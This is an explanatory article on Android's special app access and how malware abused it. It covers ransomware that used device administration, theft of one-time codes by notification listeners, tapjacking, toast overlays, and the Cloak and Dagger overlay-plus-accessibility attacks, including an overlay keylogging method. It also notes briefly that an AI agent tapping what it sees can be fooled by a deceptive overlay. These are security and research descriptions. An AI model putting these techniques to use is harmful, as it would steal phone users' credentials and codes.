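# Special app access on Android: the most powerful app capabilities, their abuse and AI agents

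## How Android grants permissions and what special app access is

Android is Google's operating system for phones and tablets. Most of what an Android app does stays inside that app, but a few capabilities let an app draw on top of other apps, read every notification that arrives, lock or wipe the device, or read the screen and tap on it for the user. These capabilities are called special app access, and the user grants them by turning on a switch in the Settings app rather than by answering a pop-up question. Screen readers for blind people and some of the software companies use to manage employees' phones depend on special app access. Banking trojans (malware that poses as a useful app in order to steal from bank accounts) also depend on it, as do, more recently, AI agents that carry out tasks by operating a phone's screen.

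### The sandbox and the manifest

Without any permission, an Android app can do very little, because it runs in a sandbox. Android runs each app in its own process and gives it its own user ID, a number Linux uses to distinguish people who share a computer. The kernel, the core of the operating system, then separates two apps much as it would separate two people's accounts. *Application Sandbox*, part of the Android Open Source Project's documentation, gives the example of an app A that tries to read app B's data or dial the phone. Both attempts fail because A's user ID doesn't give it the right to do either.

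Unlike an Android app, a program on most desktop computers runs with the full authority of the person who started it, so ransomware can encrypt all of that person's files without breaking the system's rules. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019), written on behalf of Google's Android security team, draws this contrast and argues that if an app never has the user's full powers, nobody can trick the user into giving it other apps' data. The paper's list of threats includes apps that read another app's screen or inject taps into it. An accessibility service, which is a background service meant for people with disabilities, does both by design. Special app access is thus a set of deliberate exceptions to the sandbox, and it matters a good deal how an app obtains one.

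Granting a permission starts with the manifest, a file in every app that lists the app's parts and the permissions it may need. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (Solanki, Laxmi and Gaur, 2026) reproduces part of WhatsApp's manifest, including lines for the camera, the internet and the state of the phone. These lines only request permissions. When an app asks for the phone's location, Android's location service looks up the app's user ID and checks whether that ID holds the location permission. The service does the check because apps can't be relied on to restrict themselves, according to AICP's *Android permissions for system developers*, a community project's copy of the guide that Android's engineers wrote for one another.

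### At installation, in a dialog, or in Settings

*Permissions on Android*, a page in Google's Android Developers documentation, sorts permissions by how an app obtains them. Each permission is labeled with a protection level, which determines the procedure for obtaining it.

Android grants install-time permissions when the user installs the app, without asking for a separate decision. Most, such as internet access, have the protection level "normal" and carry little risk. Others have the level "signature", and Android grants them only to an app that has the same cryptographic signature as the app or system that defined the permission.

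Runtime permissions, whose level is "dangerous", cover things like the camera, the microphone, contacts and location. Up to Android 5.1, users granted these all at once when they installed an app. Since Android 6.0, according to Android Open Source Project, an app has had to ask while it is running, and the system shows a dialog where the user can allow or deny the request. According to Mayrhofer and colleagues, Google made the change because it had realised that users could not judge such requests at installation. Android 10 let users limit location access to when they are using the app, and Android 11 added a button for granting access just once. Since Android 11, according to Android Developers, the dialog also stops appearing after a user has denied the same permission twice, and apps built for Android 11 or later lose their runtime permissions if they go unused for a few months.

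Special permissions have the level "appop", and Android shows no dialog for them. The user has to turn on a switch in Settings instead. Any app can define a permission, but only Google and the device makers can define a special one, and they generally do so for particularly powerful actions such as drawing over other apps. Mayrhofer and colleagues, who write of the "much higher granting friction" of special permissions, rank them in the middle of five classes of rising severity, above runtime permissions and below those that Android reserves for preinstalled apps and for apps signed with the system's own key.

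Background location is a runtime permission, but it partly resembles special app access because, since Android 11, the user completes the grant in Settings (Android Developers Blog, 2020).

### App ops

An "appop", short for app operation, is a record Android keeps of whether an app may perform a particular operation. Android Developers' *AppOpsManager* lists the values it can take. If the value is "allowed", the operation can go ahead. If it is "ignored", the operation fails silently, and the app receives nothing or placeholder data and keeps running. If it is "errored", the operation fails with an error that typically crashes the app. If it is "default", Android uses its ordinary check. For a special permission, this checks whether the app already holds the permission by some other route.

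Apps can often get special access in another way. *Allow setup app to have SAW permission*, a code change in the community Android version OmniROM, shows seven labels for the permission to draw over other apps, including "appop", "signature" and "installer". An app that qualifies under one of the labels other than "appop", for instance because the phone's maker signed it with the system's key, can draw over other apps without anyone turning on a switch. An ordinary developer's app can only use the app op, which denies access by default. Once the user has set a value for the app op, that value overrides the underlying grant, whether it allows or denies access.

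The switch in Settings changes one entry in a table, and there are other ways to change that entry. A developer can do it with a single command when the phone is plugged into a computer. Administrators can do it by policy on company phones. Samsung Knox's *Grant special permissions for an app* offers them "Appear on top" and "Notification access", among others, with no request on the device. Since Android 11, the system has also automatically granted the drawing permission to apps that screen calls, and to apps that record the screen for as long as they are recording. Android's engineers warn each other that most special permissions have such exceptions and that their own description is only a guideline.

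App ops also keep a log that only system components can read. Each time an app uses the camera, for example, the system component that provides the camera is supposed to record the operation.

### Switches that turn on a service

For three of the strongest capabilities, the app supplies a component, the user turns it on, and Android then connects to the component and sends it events. With a special permission, by contrast, the app calls the system, which checks the app op. An accessibility service can read what other apps show and act in them. A notification listener receives the notifications of all apps and can dismiss them. A device administrator can enforce policies such as locking or wiping the phone.

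An app with an accessibility service must name the permission BIND_ACCESSIBILITY_SERVICE in its manifest. According to Android Developers, this ensures that only the system can connect to the service. The line is confusing because it looks like a request for more power, but the engineers' guide that AICP mirrors states that the system holds this permission and the app does not. The app gains nothing from the line until a user turns the service on.

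People tend to ignore this distinction in everyday use. Mayrhofer and colleagues count device administrators and notification listeners among the special access permissions, Samsung does the same with notification access, and users control all of them with a switch in Settings. In the broad sense, then, special app access includes both kinds.

The switches for these permissions are in different parts of Settings. Special permissions are under Settings > Apps > Special app access, though the path varies slightly by maker. On the phones that ASUS's *[Phone] How to set the special access rights for apps?* covers, the user opens "App & notifications", then "Special app access", then "Display over other apps", and picks the app. Notification access and device administrators are usually on the same page, although some makers put device administrators under security. Accessibility services have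 their own Settings page, which Google's compatibility rules, set out in Android Open Source Project's *3.2. Soft API Compatibility*, require on any device that supports such services from outside developers. As a result, someone who checks "Special app access" for apps with too much power can miss one that reads the whole screen through an accessibility service.

### One grant, step by step

Google describes the intended procedure in Android Developers' *Request special permissions*, using the harmless example of an email app that needs a special permission to set exact alarms so it can send a message at an exact time.

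The developer declares the permission in the manifest and ties it to a specific feature. The app does nothing about the permission until the user schedules an email, when it calls a function that checks whether the permission has been granted. Each special permission has its own function for this, and the app should call it before every use, since the user may have turned the permission off. If the app doesn't have the permission, it shows a screen that explains which permission it needs and why, how to find the switch, and how to decline. If the user agrees, the app sends Android a message, known as an intent, that opens the matching page in Settings. The app pauses while the user turns on the switch or leaves it off. When the user returns, the app resumes and calls the same function again, because this is the only way to check whether the user granted the permission. The app sets the exact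 alarm if it has the permission, and otherwise sets one that goes off within a window of time.

A dialog is far quicker. The app makes one call, Android shows a box over the app, and the user taps once without leaving it. The engineers' guide treats that tap as a minor decision. Its example is a user who presses a button to find the nearest cash machine, expects a question about location, and confirms it. The guide concludes that if people often deny a request, the app asked for something they did not expect.

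### What the detour achieves

The same engineers call the granting of special permissions "intentionally very heavy weight". Very few apps should ever hold one, and the effort is meant to make the user understand why it is needed. Mayrhofer and colleagues add that people who see yes/no prompts all the time stop reading them. Having to open Settings is at least different from answering another prompt.

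Android has gone back and forth on how much effort it should take to let an app draw over other apps. At first an app could send the user only to a general page. *Intents to 'draw over other apps' should go direct*, a code change by the Android developer Billy Lau, took the user straight to the requesting app's own switch. Android 11 went back to a list of apps from which the user must first pick the right one. In the note attached to that change, *Ignore "package:&lt;package&gt;" in MANAGE_OVERLAY_PERMISSION intent*, Rufino explains that the direct route made it too easy for malicious apps to fool people, that Google knew of malware that tried, and that some friction would "hopefully" give users more time to consider. The note has no measurements to support this guess about how people behave. Sending users to a list did not become a general policy either. Rufino believed that other kinds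 of special access already did so, but the engineers' guide from around 2020 describes opening the app's own page as the usual way.

A firmer advantage of a system-drawn screen is that the app cannot reword it. For the drawing permission, Google's compatibility rules in Android Open Source Project's *CDD* require the page to look the same whichever app opened it and whatever information that app passed along. But this protects only the part of the procedure that takes place in Settings. The app writes the explanation that comes before, including the directions to the switch. A fraudulent app can therefore follow Google's recommended steps exactly and still lie in that explanation, which is the only place where the user learns what the permission is for.

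People can also use Settings to review and revoke the permissions they have granted, but Android's engineers acknowledge that few users ever revisit their earlier choices. Google describes its automatic reset for unused apps as applying to runtime permissions, so a forgotten special permission can stay on for years.

No version of the screen shows what an app will do with its access. *Intent-Aware Permission Architecture* (2022) criticizes Android permissions in general for disclosing only the kind of data involved, whereas a doctor must disclose the purpose and scope of what a patient agrees to. This missing information matters more for special access, because the same switch turns on accessibility access for both a screen reader and a trojan, and the two may behave alike for the first few minutes. Android also does not ask the developers of the apps whose screens an accessibility service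 will read when a user turns it on, although Android's security model is based on the idea that the user, the developer and the platform must all agree before anything happens.

Special app access relies on a switch whose safety depends on the user working out whether an app is honest. This is hard to reconcile with the view of Mayrhofer and colleagues that an operating system must not offload a difficult problem onto the user. It is also hard to reconcile with the view of Solanki and colleagues, who regard users as the weak link and think such decisions cannot be left to them alone. Android still relied on these switches for more than a decade, until Android 13 began to block some of them for apps from outside an app store. Bayton, a site on managing Android devices, records the notice users see as "For your security, this setting is currently unavailable."

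## 2009 to 2014: accessibility services, device administration and notification listeners

The accessibility switch, one of those that Android 13 began to block in 2022, dates from Android 1.6 (2009). Google added it for people who cannot see the screen. Device administration followed in Android 2.2 (2010), for companies that wanted some control over their employees' phones. Notification access was added in Android 4.3 (2013), and smartwatches were among its expected uses.

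### Accessibility services

A blind person needs a program that reads aloud whatever another app is showing, which the sandbox is meant to prevent. *More accessibility features in Android 1.6* (Raman, 2009) announced Google's workaround, a built-in screen reader and a speech engine that let people use most apps without looking at the phone. Google also let outside developers write similar services. Google's *Android 1.6 Platform Highlights* said users would be able to download these and enable them in Settings, and gave developers modest examples, such as a sound when a new window opens or a vibration at the top of a list.

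This was a big improvement for screen reader developers. One recalled in Google's *Moving accessibility forward on Android* that almost no earlier platform had offered such an interface, so each new version of their product had taken a lot of hacks and investigation. On Android, developers wrote a service, declared it in the manifest, and turned the events it received into speech.

Google has narrowed its description of who accessibility services are for. An older Android guide, kept online by the French technical college IUT de Fontainebleau, mentions people who are driving, minding a young child or attending a very loud party, as well as users with disabilities. The current reference page, Google's *AccessibilityService*, says that services "should only be used to assist users with disabilities". This is an instruction to developers, and the programming interface does not check whether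 the user has a disability.

The interface consists of events, a description of the screen, and actions. Android sends the service an event whenever something changes in an app's interface, such as when the user presses a button or moves to another field. The service specifies beforehand which kinds of event it should receive and, optionally, from which apps. It can also have Android wait until a burst of changes has settled, because each event requires a resource-intensive call from one process to another.

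The service reads the screen by requesting the accessibility tree, a structured description of the buttons, text and fields in a window. This gives it text and labels directly, without having to recognise letters in a picture. Each item in the tree is a node. According to Google's *AccessibilityNodeInfo*, a node carries both content and the actions that a service can request from it, such as a click. The tree can differ from the app's own layout. For example, a single custom control can appear as several nodes.

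Suppose a blind user wants to delete a photo, and the gallery app opens a dialog that reads "Delete this photo?" and has Cancel and Delete buttons.

1. Android sends the screen reader an event for the new window.
2. The screen reader requests the window's tree, finds the question and the two buttons, and passes the question to the speech engine.
3. The user swipes across the screen. The screen reader has asked for a mode called touch exploration, so Android reports the swipe to it instead of passing the touch to the gallery app. The screen reader moves its focus to Cancel and speaks the button's name.
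4. The user swipes again, hears "Delete", and double-taps.
5. The screen reader requests a click from the Delete node, and the gallery app deletes the photo as if a finger had pressed the button.
6. The dialog closes, Android sends another event, and the screen reader starts on whatever is now showing.

The service performs the click in step 5. The screen reader waits for the double tap only because its developer programmed it to. Android lets a service click on something without any touch from the user. Another service could look for a button labeled "Confirm transfer" in a banking app and click it with nobody touching the phone. Banking trojans exploited this from 2016 on.

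Google kept giving apps new powers for years. The dates below come from the reference page and, for Android 4.3, from the release notes in Google's *Android 4.3 APIs*.

| Android version | What accessibility services gained |
|---|---|
| 1.6 (2009) | Events about changes in other apps |
| 4.1 (2012) | A direct request for the active window's tree; system actions such as Back and Home |
| 4.3 (2013) | Key presses; selecting, cutting, copying and pasting text |
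| 5.0 (2014) | The contents of every window the user can interact with |
| 7.0 (2016) | Taps and swipes anywhere on the screen |
| 11 (2020) | Screenshots |
| 13 (2022) | Typing through the interface that keyboards use |
| 14 (2023) | Screenshots of a single window |

Google gave accessibility services access to key presses so that people with a physical keyboard could trigger actions that had previously needed a touch. For this to work, the service receives each key press before the app does and can stop it from reaching the app.

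Taps and swipes let a service work around badly built apps. Many apps don't respond properly when a service requests a click from a node, so the reference page suggests that a service other than a screen reader can tap the button's position instead. Android treats the tap as if the user had made it, and cancels any gesture the user is making at that moment. Services had largely depended on apps to offer actions in their trees, but with gestures they could press a button in an app that offered none.

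Screenshots also show things that the tree leaves out. The reference page mentions software that uses machine learning to interpret screenshots. But a request for a screenshot of a window fails if the window contains content marked as secure.

Google also recognized early on that the accessibility interface was useful for automation in general. Android 4.3 introduced UiAutomation, a testing tool that uses the interface to read the screen and inject touches and key presses across apps. It was meant for developers testing their own software, who start it with a command from a computer.

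Since Android 4.3, an accessibility service has had to list certain capabilities in a file that comes with the app, and calling one that isn't listed does nothing. The developer writes the list, so this restrains careless developers more than dishonest ones. The user has one switch for everything on the list and can't, for example, let a service read the screen but forbid it to tap.

When a user turns on an accessibility service, recent versions of Android show a warning that asks whether the service may have "full control" of the device. That is a fair description of the access, and a blind person has to accept it to use TalkBack, Android's standard screen reader.

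### Device administration

Companies that put their email on employees' phones worry about the phones being lost. Google's *Device administration overview* gives the example of Exchange, Microsoft's mail system. Through Android's built-in email app, Exchange administrators could require a PIN or password on every phone and erase lost phones remotely.

The app that does this on the phone is a device administrator. It can require a password of a certain length, lock the phone after one to 60 minutes without use, and wipe it after too many wrong passwords. It can also lock or wipe the phone immediately. Originally, it could also set a new password itself. Android 3.0 added rules on password complexity, password expiry and storage encryption, and Android 4.0 let an administrator disable the camera. If a phone has several administrators, the strictest rule applies.

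Getting this status takes less effort than turning on an accessibility service. The app makes one call, and Android opens an activation screen where the user accepts or declines. If the user declines, the app stays on the phone without administrator powers, and the company may refuse to sync the user's mail. The app can also supply its reason for requesting administrator status, which Android shows on the activation screen. A fraudulent app can therefore display a false explanation on a system screen, which Google's later rules for the drawing permission were designed to prevent.

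Most of the trouble came from a further rule that users must deactivate a device administrator before they can uninstall it. This makes sense for a company, because it stops employees from casually deleting the app that enforces the password rules. But many people had never heard of device administrators and saw only a grey Uninstall button. Android Police (2016) described a writer whose friends kept asking for help with apps they took for viruses because they couldn't uninstall them. Most were harmless apps for locking the screen. Even someone who knew to deactivate the app first might have to search for the list of administrators.

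### Malware that would not uninstall

Malware also exploited the rule that users must deactivate a device administrator before uninstalling it. In June 2013, researchers at the antivirus company Kaspersky described a trojan they called Obad, as The Register's *Sneaky new Android Trojan is WORST yet discovered* (2013) reported. It sent text messages to premium-rate numbers, installed other malware and passed copies of itself to nearby phones over Bluetooth. It asked for administrator status as soon as it started. According to Kaspersky's *The most sophisticated Android Trojan*, it then used a previously unknown bug in Android to keep itself off the list of administrators, so users had nowhere to deactivate it and couldn't uninstall it.

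Obad was rare, making up at most 0.15% of the attempts to infect mobile devices that Kaspersky recorded over three days. It also depended on a bug that Kaspersky reported to Google, and Google could fix it without removing any capabilities from legitimate device administrators.

Ransomware was a harder problem, because it used device administration as Google had designed it. The first programs that locked phones for ransom repeatedly brought a ransom note to the front of the screen. A determined owner could remove them by restarting the phone in Safe Mode, which runs it without downloaded apps, then deactivating the administrator and uninstalling the program. In September 2015 the antivirus company ESET reported Lockerpin, which got past this remedy by changing the phone's PIN (*Aggressive Android ransomware spreading fast*, 2015). It was the first program of this kind that ESET had found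 in circulation.

Lockerpin posed as an app for pornographic videos and spread through unofficial app stores, forums and torrents. Earlier versions asked the victim to make them a device administrator. Later versions opened the activation screen and covered it with a fake update window, so victims who clicked through the update unknowingly pressed the activation button underneath.

The program then set a new PIN and demanded $500 from the owner for allegedly viewing forbidden material. Even if the owner paid, the attackers couldn't unlock the phone, because Lockerpin chose the PIN at random and never sent it to them.

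Victims who tried to deactivate the administrator didn't get far either. At that time Android notified an administrator when the user was about to deactivate it, so that a company's app could show a warning about the consequences. Lockerpin used the notice to put up another false window, and pressing "Continue" in it restored the program's powers. It also tried to shut down three antivirus apps, one of them ESET's. (ESET says that its own app withstood this, which is the sort of thing a vendor would say, though it may well be true.)

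For most people, the only way to get back into the phone was a factory reset, which erases everything on it. An owner who already had root access (full control of the operating system) and had turned on debugging could instead delete the file that held the PIN. If the phone had a company's management software on it, that software could set a new PIN, using the same kind of power that had caused the problem.

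More than 75% of the infected devices ESET saw were in the United States. ESET doesn't give the total number of infected devices, so the percentage shows where the attackers targeted people but not how many they affected.

In the last quarter of 2015, Symantec, another antivirus company, found variants of a program called Lockdroid.E that did the same thing as Lockerpin by calling resetPassword, a function open to any device administrator. Even people who removed Lockdroid.E could still be locked out by the password it had set. Because the attack didn't rely on a bug, Google could stop it only by removing the function, or at least most of it.

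### How Google withdrew the powers

In Android 7.0, released in 2016, Google stopped device administrators from changing an existing lock screen password and from receiving notice that the user was about to deactivate them. Google (2016) said ransomware had used both tactics. The same release stopped apps from drawing windows over permission dialogs, which some apps had done to obtain permissions.

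The protection worked only if the user had set a PIN before installing the ransomware, according to Google's *How we stop fraudulent apps from holding you ransom*. An attacker could still set a PIN on a phone that had none. The change also did not protect the many phones that stayed on older versions of Android.

Android 7.1 made the greyed-out Uninstall button work for administrator apps. Tapping it now opened a screen that explained that the app was an administrator and offered to deactivate it, after which the normal uninstall prompt appeared. The six-year wait for this change seems a little odd, since it hardly affected legitimate administrators. Users could already deactivate them if they found the right page.

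The limit on passwords caused a problem for companies, because employees who forgot theirs were now in the same position as Lockerpin's victims. Microsoft's *Android 7 (Nougat) Removes Remote Password Reset* told customers that management software from any vendor could no longer reset a forgotten password on an Android 7 phone, and that the only option was a factory reset.

By then Google had a different plan for companies. According to Google's *Device admin deprecation*, the basic weakness of device administration is that any app can become an administrator if the user authorizes it. Companies wanted stronger powers, such as preventing employees from removing the administrator or keeping a phone under management after a factory reset. Giving those powers to any app that could trick a user into authorizing it would be reckless, since ransomware had already abused the weaker ones.

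Android 5.0 introduced two replacements for device administration in 2014. A fully managed device is one that a company owns and controls as a whole. A work profile is a separate container for work apps and their data on an employee's own phone. The company can erase the profile without affecting the employee's personal photos and messages.

Google phased out the old interface over several releases. It announced the timetable in *Why it's time for enterprises to adopt Android's modern device management APIs* while Android 8 was current, so that companies could move their phones over. Android 9 (2018) deprecated the administrator's rules on passwords, the camera and some lock-screen features, which meant they still worked but developers should stop using them. In Android 10 (2019), those rules began to fail with an error in apps built for that version. Android 11 (2020) ended password resets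 by device administrators.

Google aimed the Android 10 change at companies, and it did little against malware. It applied only to apps built for Android 10, and an attacker can build for an older version. Google also kept the functions for locking and wiping a phone, because consumer apps such as Find My Device need them for lost phones. A malicious app that becomes an administrator today can still lock the screen or erase the data, but it can't change the PIN.

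After Android 10, the email apps for which Google had built the device administration interface could still become administrators but could no longer enforce password rules, which had been their main reason to use it. Google suggested that they set up a work profile themselves, leave the job to dedicated management software, or require a password only for the app itself.

Moving a phone from device administration to full management requires a factory reset. This is inconvenient for companies, and Google recommended that they leave existing phones as they were and enroll only new ones. The reset is also a barrier to malware, because an attacker can't gain full management of a phone in daily use by getting its owner to press a button. A work profile needs no reset, which makes it much easier to adopt, and some later banking trojans created their own work profiles.

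### Notification listeners

Before 2013, Android had no supported way for an app to read other apps' notifications, so developers who needed this wrote accessibility services instead. Android Police (2013) names products that did so, such as the notification app Light Flow, the automation app Tasker and the Pebble, an early smartwatch. To see their messages on a Pebble, users had to turn on the same kind of service that reads the screen for blind people.

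Android 4.3 introduced a narrower tool for these developers, the notification listener, and Google told them in the release notes to use it instead of the accessibility interface. Of the three capabilities, only this one gave some apps less reason to ask for a more powerful one. But Google did not force anyone to switch, and it expanded the accessibility interface in the same release.

The warning for notification access became public before the feature was released, when Android Police found it in a leaked version of Android 4.3 for Samsung's Galaxy S4. The warning said that the app could "read all notifications posted by the system or any installed app", including contact names and the text of messages, and that it could dismiss notifications and press the buttons in them. This is more concrete than a phrase like "full control", and a careful reader would know quite well what they were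 allowing.

The site also found the leak confusing, because the permission for notification listeners had the protection level "signature", which seemed to rule out everyone except Google and phone makers, but there would be no point in warning users about Google's own apps. As with accessibility services, the system holds this permission, not the app.

A smartwatch's companion app on the phone can act as a notification listener and send the text of messages to the watch over Bluetooth, a use that the Android Developers Blog suggested when Google launched the feature in July 2013. When a message arrives, the messaging app posts a notification, and Android passes it to the companion app, which sends the text to the watch. If the wearer swipes the message away on the watch, the companion app asks Android to dismiss the notification on the phone as well. If the notification has a reply button,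 the companion app can fill in the wearer's answer and send it.

According to Google's *NotificationListenerService*, a listener can currently fetch all the notifications showing, detect when and why one disappears, dismiss one or all of them, and snooze one for a chosen time. It can also request that the phone stay quiet while another device rings, and request a change in which notifications are allowed to interrupt the user.

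Since Android 12, users have been able to withhold certain types of notification, such as conversations or silent notifications, from a particular listener. A listener receives every type unless the developer or the user has chosen specific ones. Android ignores listeners that run inside a work profile, and a company can prevent listeners elsewhere on the phone from receiving the work profile's notifications. Up to Android 10, phones with very little memory did not allow listeners.

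None of this addressed one-time codes, the most valuable thing that appears in notifications. Many banks confirm a login or a payment by texting the customer a code, assuming that a thief who has stolen the password doesn't have the phone. The messaging app then shows the text in a notification, usually with the full code. A listener receives it immediately and can send it to a thief's server, just as a companion app sends it to a watch, in time for the thief to use the code before it expires a few minutes later.

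The malicious app doesn't need permission to read text messages for this, because it reads the code from the notification. It can also read codes that arrive by email or in a chat app, as long as they appear in a notification. It can then dismiss the notification before the owner looks at the phone. The message stays in the inbox, but people who aren't expecting a code have little reason to check.

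A thief who has the code still needs the password and has to get it some other way, for example with a fake login screen drawn over the banking app. But if a bank relied on texted codes as its second security check, turning on one switch in Settings could defeat that check by letting an app read the codes. This remained possible for eleven years, until Android 15 began to hide such codes from most notification listeners in 2024.

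## From 2015: drawing over other apps and overlay attacks

An overlay is a window that one app draws on top of another. Thieves use overlays to put fake login screens over banking apps, but Android allows them because they have many legitimate uses. Facebook Messenger's chat heads, for example, are small round pictures of friends that float over whatever app is open. Some music players and weather apps have similar floating controls, and a screen dimmer such as Red Moon covers the screen with a tinted overlay to make it easier on the eyes at night.

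Google had told developers that very few apps should use the permission to draw over other apps. But *Cloak and Dagger* (Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues, 2017) found that about 10% of top apps on Google Play requested it (454 of 4,455).

### How apps got the permission

Google changed the procedure twice in late 2015. Before Android 6.0, the permission had the level "dangerous", so users accepted it along with everything else when they installed an app, according to CommonsWare's *SYSTEM_ALERT_WINDOW, Android O, and Disappointment*, a post by a writer of Android programming books. (They may not have noticed it even then. On *Cloak & Dagger* (Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues, 2017), the website for their paper, the researchers write that Android 5 left this permission off the list it showed at installation.)

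Android 6.0 made drawing over other apps a special permission with a switch in Settings. Fratantonio and colleagues observed that, from Android 6.0.1, apps installed through the Play Store got the permission automatically if they requested it, without notice to the user. For other apps, the user generally still had to find the switch.

The switch had protected people only by making them stop and decide, and apps from the Play Store now arrived with it already on. Users also got no other notice of the permission, because Android no longer listed permissions when they installed an app built for Android 6 or later, and special permissions have no dialog. To find out that a new game could draw over their bank's app, users had to open a page in Settings that they had no particular reason to visit.

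As far as the researchers could tell, Google did this on purpose, because apps with hundreds of millions of users, such as Facebook and Uber, requested the permission and a prompt would have annoyed a lot of people. Without a prompt, the main safeguard was Google Play's review. The researchers tested the review by submitting an app that requested both overlay and accessibility access and contained undisguised code for downloading and running other programs. Google approved it within a few hours.

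### The fake login screen and the deceptive cover

The developer of an overlay chooses whether it catches touches or lets them through to whatever is underneath. Each setting makes a different attack possible.

A malicious app can steal passwords with a fake login screen. It waits until the victim opens, for example, a banking app, and then draws a copy of the bank's login page over the real one. The copy catches the victim's touches, so whatever the victim types goes to the malicious app. Banking trojans made this one step of a longer theft. The attacker has to know when the bank's app is open, because a bank login that appears over a game would look strange. The victim may also become suspicious after entering a password and still not being logged in.

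In one kind of overlay attack, the malicious app opens a page in Settings and covers it with a picture that lets touches through, such as a game with a "Start" button drawn exactly where the real switch is. When the victim taps "Start", the touch turns on the switch. This is known as tapjacking or clickjacking, and the ransomware Lockerpin used it in 2015 to become a device administrator. An AI agent that taps what it sees on the screen can be tricked in a similar way.

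Android made tapjacking harder by hiding what the victim touched from the attacker. An overlay that lets a touch through to the app below doesn't receive it. The developer can have Android report touches outside the overlay, but if a touch lands in another app, Android gives its position as (0,0). This makes attacks that need several taps difficult, because the attacker can't tell when to change the overlay's picture for the next tap.

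### Cloak and Dagger

Fratantonio and colleagues, of UC Santa Barbara and Georgia Tech, got around these difficulties by combining overlays with an accessibility service. An attacker who has only overlays can change what the victim sees but can't respond properly to what the victim does. An accessibility service can press buttons in other apps, but without an overlay to hide this, the victim sees it happening. An app with both can press buttons behind an overlay and change the overlay whenever the victim expects something to change.

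The attack starts with one app from Google Play, which gets the overlay permission automatically but has to trick the victim into turning on its accessibility service. Google had already added a defence against this after a researcher at the security company Skycure showed that an attacker could cover the OK button that confirms an accessibility service. Android marks a touch as "obscured" if it passed through another app's window, and the OK button rejects marked touches.

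Fratantonio and colleagues built an app that fills the screen with overlays that catch touches, except for a hole over the OK button. The victim sees what looks like a tutorial page with an OK button. No overlay covers the button, so Android doesn't mark a tap on it as having passed through one. The hole also lets the app detect when the victim taps in it. The app receives the true position of any touch on an overlay, so a report of (0,0) can only mean that the victim has tapped in the hole. The app needs three such taps, not necessarily in a row: on its own entry in the accessibility settings, on the switch, and on OK.

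With accessibility access, the app can make a fake login screen much more convincing. The researchers demonstrated this on Facebook:

1. The accessibility service detects that the victim has opened Facebook's login page.
2. The app draws a false password field and a false login button exactly over the real ones.
3. The victim types the password and presses the false button.
4. The service copies the password into the real field and presses the real button, and the app removes its overlays.

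The victim is now logged in to Facebook, as expected. The attacker has the password and can check it by watching whether the login succeeds.

The same app could also install a second, more dangerous app while an overlay played a video. Behind the video, its accessibility service allowed sideloading in Settings, pressed "Install", turned on every permission for the new app and made it a device administrator. Android's mark for obscured touches didn't prevent this, because Android didn't apply it to presses by an accessibility service. The service could also learn the phone's PIN from the keypad on the lock screen, then later unlock the phone and use it with the screen off. On the researchers' test phone, a Nexus 5 with Android 6.0.1, this didn't work against an unlock pattern, because they knew of no way for a service to swipe.

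One of the attacks needed only the overlay permission, and it exploited Google's own defence. The app lays a small invisible overlay on each key of the keyboard, numbered from 0 at the bottom of the stack to 42 at the top. The overlays let touches through, so the keyboard works normally. Each overlay still gets a notice of every touch. The notice leaves out the position but includes the mark that shows whether the touch passed through an overlay higher in the stack. If the victim presses the key under overlay 12, overlays 0 to 11 get a marked notice and overlays 12 to 42 an unmarked one. The app counts 12 marked notices, which identifies the key. By repeating this for each key press, the app records everything the victim types, including passwords.

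### The user study and Google's response

The researchers tried the attacks on 20 people from a research institution, including doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and administrative staff. They told the participants that they had built a new security mechanism and wanted to know whether it had noticeable effects. Each participant did every task both with and without the attack, in random order.

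In the first task, participants pressed "Start Tutorial", "Next" and "OK" and then watched an animation of about 20 seconds. During the attack, the three taps turned on the accessibility service, and the animation hid the installation of a second app disguised as "Google Parental Control". None of the 20 noticed. In the second task, they logged in to Facebook with a test account, and 18 noticed no difference between the two runs. The other two saw glitches caused by bugs in the researchers' prototype (one had pressed Enter on the keyboard instead of the login button) but didn't suspect an attack.

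At the end, the researchers told the participants that the first app was malicious and let them look around the phone. Even then, nobody worked out what had happened. One participant found "Google Parental Control" in the list of device administrators and thought it was part of the system. Two of the 20 knew what the overlay permission was, five could describe accessibility services, and nobody knew both.

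Even if one person in ten would notice such an attack, there is about a 12% chance that nobody in a group of twenty would. The phone also wasn't the participants' own, so they knew less about how it normally behaved. On the other hand, the cover story had told them to look for differences, and several reported ones unrelated to the attack. For instance, one thought the video was shorter during the attack and another thought it was longer. They also had a clean run to compare with, which people who are just using their phones wouldn't have.

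Google acknowledged the findings but marked some of the bug reports "won't fix". Android 7.1.2 hid overlays while the user viewed an app's ordinary permissions, but not on the pages for special permissions and accessibility services, where deceptive overlays did the most damage. Only 7.1% of Android devices ran any version of Android 7 in June 2017, according to *Cloak & Dagger*. Google also changed its keyboard to send accessibility services the word "Dot" in place of each password character. The researchers got around this within weeks, because the services could still read a nearly unique number assigned to each key.

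When the press reported the findings, a Google spokesperson said that Play Protect, the company's malware scanner, would now detect and block such apps, and that Android 8 would add further protections. Google could add the detection quickly, but recognizing the researchers' apps doesn't fix the flaws they exploited.

The researchers wanted Google to stop granting the overlay permission automatically and to look more closely at apps that requested both kinds of access. Only 17 of the 4,455 did, few enough for a person to check by hand. In the longer run, they proposed letting developers mark a button or a field as sensitive. Android would then hide all overlays while it was on the screen and prevent accessibility services from pressing or reading it. But a blind person's screen reader might need to press or read it, so the researchers suggested exempting services signed with the system's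 key. This exemption would cover TalkBack but not competing screen readers.

### Toasts

Later in 2017, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks found that an attacker could create an overlay without the overlay permission. Any app can show a toast, a short message such as "Message sent" that floats over the screen for a few seconds. The researchers' report, *Android Toast Overlay Attack*, describes how a malicious app could use a toast as an overlay on every version of Android before 8.0.

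A toast could fill the whole screen. Android 7 limited each one to 3.5 seconds, but an app could get around the limit by showing toasts in a loop, as Trend Micro's *Android Toast Vulnerability Can Expose Users to Overlay Attacks* explains. Google released a patch in September 2017, when Unit 42 knew of no attacks that used the flaw. On phones without the patch, turning off the overlay permission for every app would not have stopped an attack, because the attack didn't use that permission.

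### A narrower overlay and the right to refuse

Android 8 (2017) limited ordinary apps to one type of overlay window, which can't cover the status bar at the top of the screen or the navigation buttons at the bottom. Even if ransomware filled the rest of the screen, the victim could pull down the notifications and open Settings from there. Android also began to show a notification while an app was drawing over others, so the user could turn the overlay off.

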